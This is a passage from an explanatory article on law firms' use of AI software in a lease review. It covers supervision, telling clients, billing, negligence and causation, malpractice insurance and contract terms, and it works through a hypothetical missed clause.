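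The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance says that a supervisor may need to see only a small sample of low-risk, standardised work, as long as it includes work that the junior hasn't asked the supervisor to look at. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. The SRA wrote this about supervising people, and in its short passage on AI it asks only for "appropriate" human review. But the same approach supports sampling the software's confident answers as well as its doubtful ones.

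One of the SRA's fictional case studies closely resembles the missed clause. Six paralegals used a template to advise clients on one housing developer's leases. When the developer changed its standard terms, nobody updated the template, and the paralegals didn't realise they also had to read the leases. The supervising partner answered difficult questions but never checked a sample of the routine work, so the mistake continued for more than five years. The firm compensated its clients and paid a £15,000 fine. A firm could make the same mistake with outdated software instructions.

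### When to tell the client

Under Opinion 512, a firm must tell a client about its use of AI if the client asks, if the client's terms require it, or if the output will influence a significant decision. It must also explain any use of AI that affects the basis of the fee. Asking for consent is a separate step, needed mainly when a tool might not keep the client's information confidential.

The State Bar of California leaves more to the lawyer, who must only "consider" telling the client, depending on factors such as the risks and the client's sophistication. Morris asks for a clear threshold, which would help firms know when they don't have to tell the client.

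The SRA's warning notice contains no general rule that firms must tell clients about AI, but an English firm could still be negligent if it doesn't tell them. According to Legal Futures, the taskforce expects professionals to be able to explain to clients, at least broadly, how the AI they intend to use works. CMS reads the draft as saying that failing to disclose the use of AI will often be a breach of duty in itself.

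Under each of these tests, the firm should clearly tell the buyer that it will use software in the lease review. The software's answers determine which leases no lawyer will read, and the buyer will rely on the result when deciding whether to complete the purchase. The firm should tell the buyer before the work starts, while the buyer can still choose to pay for more reading. The firm has much less reason to raise the subject if the software only highlights passages in leases that a lawyer reads in full.

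### What the firm may charge

At the earlier reading speeds and hourly rates, and with 30 hours of set-up, the fees for the lease review would be:

| Method | Hours for 600 leases | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers read everything | 400 | $180,000 |
| Software reads, lawyers check | 110 | $55,500 |

A firm that charges by the hour may bill for the 110 hours but not for the 400 it would once have needed. Opinion 512 and the California guidance limit hourly bills to time the lawyers actually spent. If the firm reuses its instructions for another buyer and needs only 5 hours to adapt them, it can't bill the second client for the original 30. Under Opinion 512, it also generally can't charge a client for the time its lawyers spend learning a tool that they will use for other clients.

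Fixed fees are more contentious. Opinion 512 warns that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as before if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* argues that the opinion "misfires" on fees. That criticism has merit, because a client who agrees to a fixed price is paying for a finished review, however long it takes. A firm that must pass on every saving also has less reason to pay for better software or careful testing. The State Bar of California suggests flat fees as an option and lets firms build the time savings into competitive rates, but the fee agreement should make clear how far AI affects the price. This approach works well for a company that can compare quotes, but it protects individuals less, since someone hiring a lawyer for the first time may not know that the price used to reflect 400 hours of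 reading.

Whether a firm can bill a client for the software depends partly on how the provider charges for it. California treats a general subscription as overhead, which the firm has to cover from its fees. The firm can pass on a charge for using a specialised tool on one client's documents if the fee agreement says so. It may charge only what it paid, unless the client gives informed written consent to a markup. The distinction hardly matters for 600 leases, but running an expensive language model on a million emails can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A firm that pays by the document could pass that cost on to the client, but it would have to absorb the cost of an unlimited subscription.

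In England and Wales, solicitors must give clients the best possible information about the likely cost, and a client who thinks a bill is too high can ask a court to assess it. However, in a Bloomberg Law survey of 760 lawyers at firms and companies, four in ten of those at law firms said their firms don't disclose AI use on bills. This isn't necessarily improper, because a bill can be accurate without mentioning AI, but it makes it harder for a client to question the hours billed for a review.

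### Was the firm negligent?

To win a negligence claim, the buyer has to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused its loss. The duty is clear because the buyer is the firm's client, so the argument will be about whether the firm fell below the standard and whether that caused the loss.

American courts generally compare the firm with a reasonably competent lawyer in the same position, usually with help from expert witnesses. English courts often use the Bolam test, under which professionals aren't negligent if a responsible body of their peers would have done the same, as long as the practice has a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an article about medical claims, says the test still applies when professionals use AI.

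Sampling can probably meet the standard for most of the leases. The firm could cite Opinion 512's contract example, its own test results, and the fact that lawyers who read everything miss clauses too. But good average results don't excuse a mistake that the firm could easily have prevented. The buyer's expert would say that the firm knew which lease was for the warehouse and saved only $240 by not reading it in full. That lease cost its client $2 million. It's hard to see a responsible body of lawyers defending the firm's decision.

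**Refusing to use software** could also be negligent. The taskforce's example is a solicitor with a case in England's main commercial courts who doesn't tell a client that it may want to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The solicitor's mistake is failing to raise the option, so a client who hears the advice and chooses human reviewers has little ground for complaint.

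Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains that the standard of reasonable care changes as tools become common. Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert* suggests that professionals could face claims for not using AI for document review or for using it badly. For now, a claim for not using AI would be difficult in most cases. Many competent firms still have people read contracts, and under the Bolam test their evidence would help the defendant. The client would also have to show that the refusal to use AI caused a loss. The most obvious loss is higher fees. A client who claims that software would have found a decisive email would have to prove it.

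### Did the mistake cause the loss?

The buyer must also prove what would have happened if the firm had found the amendment. The best-known English case on this is *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), which also involved a buyer of shops and its solicitors' advice about leases. The client must show that it would probably have acted differently. If its loss also depends on what someone else would have done, it need only show a real chance that they would have acted in its favour, and the court reduces the damages to reflect that chance. In California, *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) requires a client in a business deal to prove that it would have had a better result without the lawyer's negligence.

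Suppose the buyer proves that it would have asked the landlord for consent, and that consent would have prevented the whole loss. In simplified form, the damages would then be:

| Chance that the landlord would have agreed | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $800,000 | Nothing |

The firm may also have a defence if the check it skipped wouldn't have found the problem. Suppose the missed clause was in an ordinary shop's lease, one of 300 in which the software found no consent clause. The firm had promised to reread a random 50 of these but never did. The sample would have had only a 17% chance (50 ÷ 300) of including that lease, so the broken promise probably didn't cause the loss.

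The defence is weaker if the software repeated its mistake. If it missed clauses in six of the 300 leases, a random sample of 50 would have had about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. The buyer could then argue that the firm would probably have found a missed clause, looked for others like it and reread the lease in question. The firm's records will be important evidence because they should show whether the errors had a common cause.

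### What insurers have seen

Insurers have begun to see claims related to AI. In May 2026, the insurance broker EPIC published a survey of claims executives at 13 insurers, which together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American law firms. Seven of the 13 said AI-related claims had increased in the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, said that insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but weren't seeing claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

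The figure counts insurers, not claims, so an insurer that went from no claims to one would count the same as one that went from ten to fifty. It also doesn't distinguish missed clauses from other mistakes with AI, and the examples in Snape's article are fabricated case citations in court filings. It can't show whether software leads to more claims than human reviewers do, because nobody has published the number of reviews of each kind. EPIC sells insurance to law firms, so it benefits when they worry about new risks.

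Older causes still account for most claims. Conflicts of interest remain the largest single cause in EPIC's survey. LAWPRO (2026), which insures lawyers in Ontario, says practice-management problems, often described as "human" errors, continued to drive claims in 2025. Reports differ on whether claims are becoming more common. Eight of the 13 insurers in EPIC's survey reported more claims than the year before, whereas *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Continue Growth Amid Emerging Risks* reports that the credit rating agency AM Best found the frequency of claims relatively stable.

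The size of claims is relevant to a firm choosing where to use software. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that only one of the 15 claims of $100 million or more in its survey appears to have involved litigation. A firm that relies on software to sort emails for litigation should therefore be careful about relying on it in the same way for a large acquisition, where a mistake is often harder to reverse.

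Most firms' existing insurance probably covers a missed clause. An insurance specialist quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says the vast majority of law firm policies have no express exclusion for AI. Underwriters have indicated that they will cover claims involving AI when firms use it "appropriately". A firm should ask its insurer what "appropriately" means before a claim arises. Clyde & Co and Browne Jacobson both suggest that insurers look at how their policies deal with AI, so a firm should also check the wording again at each renewal.

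### What contracts can shift

The firm's contract with the software provider will usually prevent it from recovering the $2 million. Providers commonly make no promise that the software's answers are accurate, and they make the customer responsible for checking them. They often exclude indirect losses and limit their total liability to the fees paid in the past year. Under that limit, a firm paying $60,000 a year could recover at most 3% of the buyer's loss, and only after proving that the provider broke the contract. When providers accept greater liability, it is usually for data breaches or copyright claims.

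A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small one probably can't. The small firm may do better to insist on a log of the files the software opens. Such a log costs the provider little, and it would have shown that the software never opened the amendment.

The buyer could try to sue the provider directly, but they have no contract with each other, and English law makes it hard to recover purely financial losses without one. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't have foreseen. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human involvement. That could matter for agents that read a whole data room and write the memo themselves.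 If a lawyer is supposed to check a tool's answers, the provider can argue that the lawyer was responsible for catching errors.

The firm and its client can agree to narrow the work. For example, the buyer can agree that lawyers will read the 20 most valuable leases, that software will search the other 580, and that nobody will look for amendments outside the data room. The buyer then accepts a known risk in return for a lower fee. American ethics rules allow such limits if they are reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A sentence saying only that the firm "may use AI" achieves very little, because the client can't tell from it which leases will go unread.

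A client's agreement to a narrower job doesn't permit the firm to do it carelessly. According to CMS, telling the client about AI doesn't excuse choosing a poor tool or failing to supervise it. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer can't limit liability for future malpractice unless the client has its own independent lawyer for that agreement, and California bans such limits outright. English firms, by contrast, can often cap their liability if the cap is reasonable, but not below the minimum insurance that the SRA requires, usually £2 million or £3 million depending on how the firm is organised.

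Precise terms can also help the client. If the agreement promises that a lawyer will read the 20 most valuable leases, and no lawyer reads the warehouse lease, which is one of them, the buyer hardly needs an expert to prove that the firm did less than it agreed.
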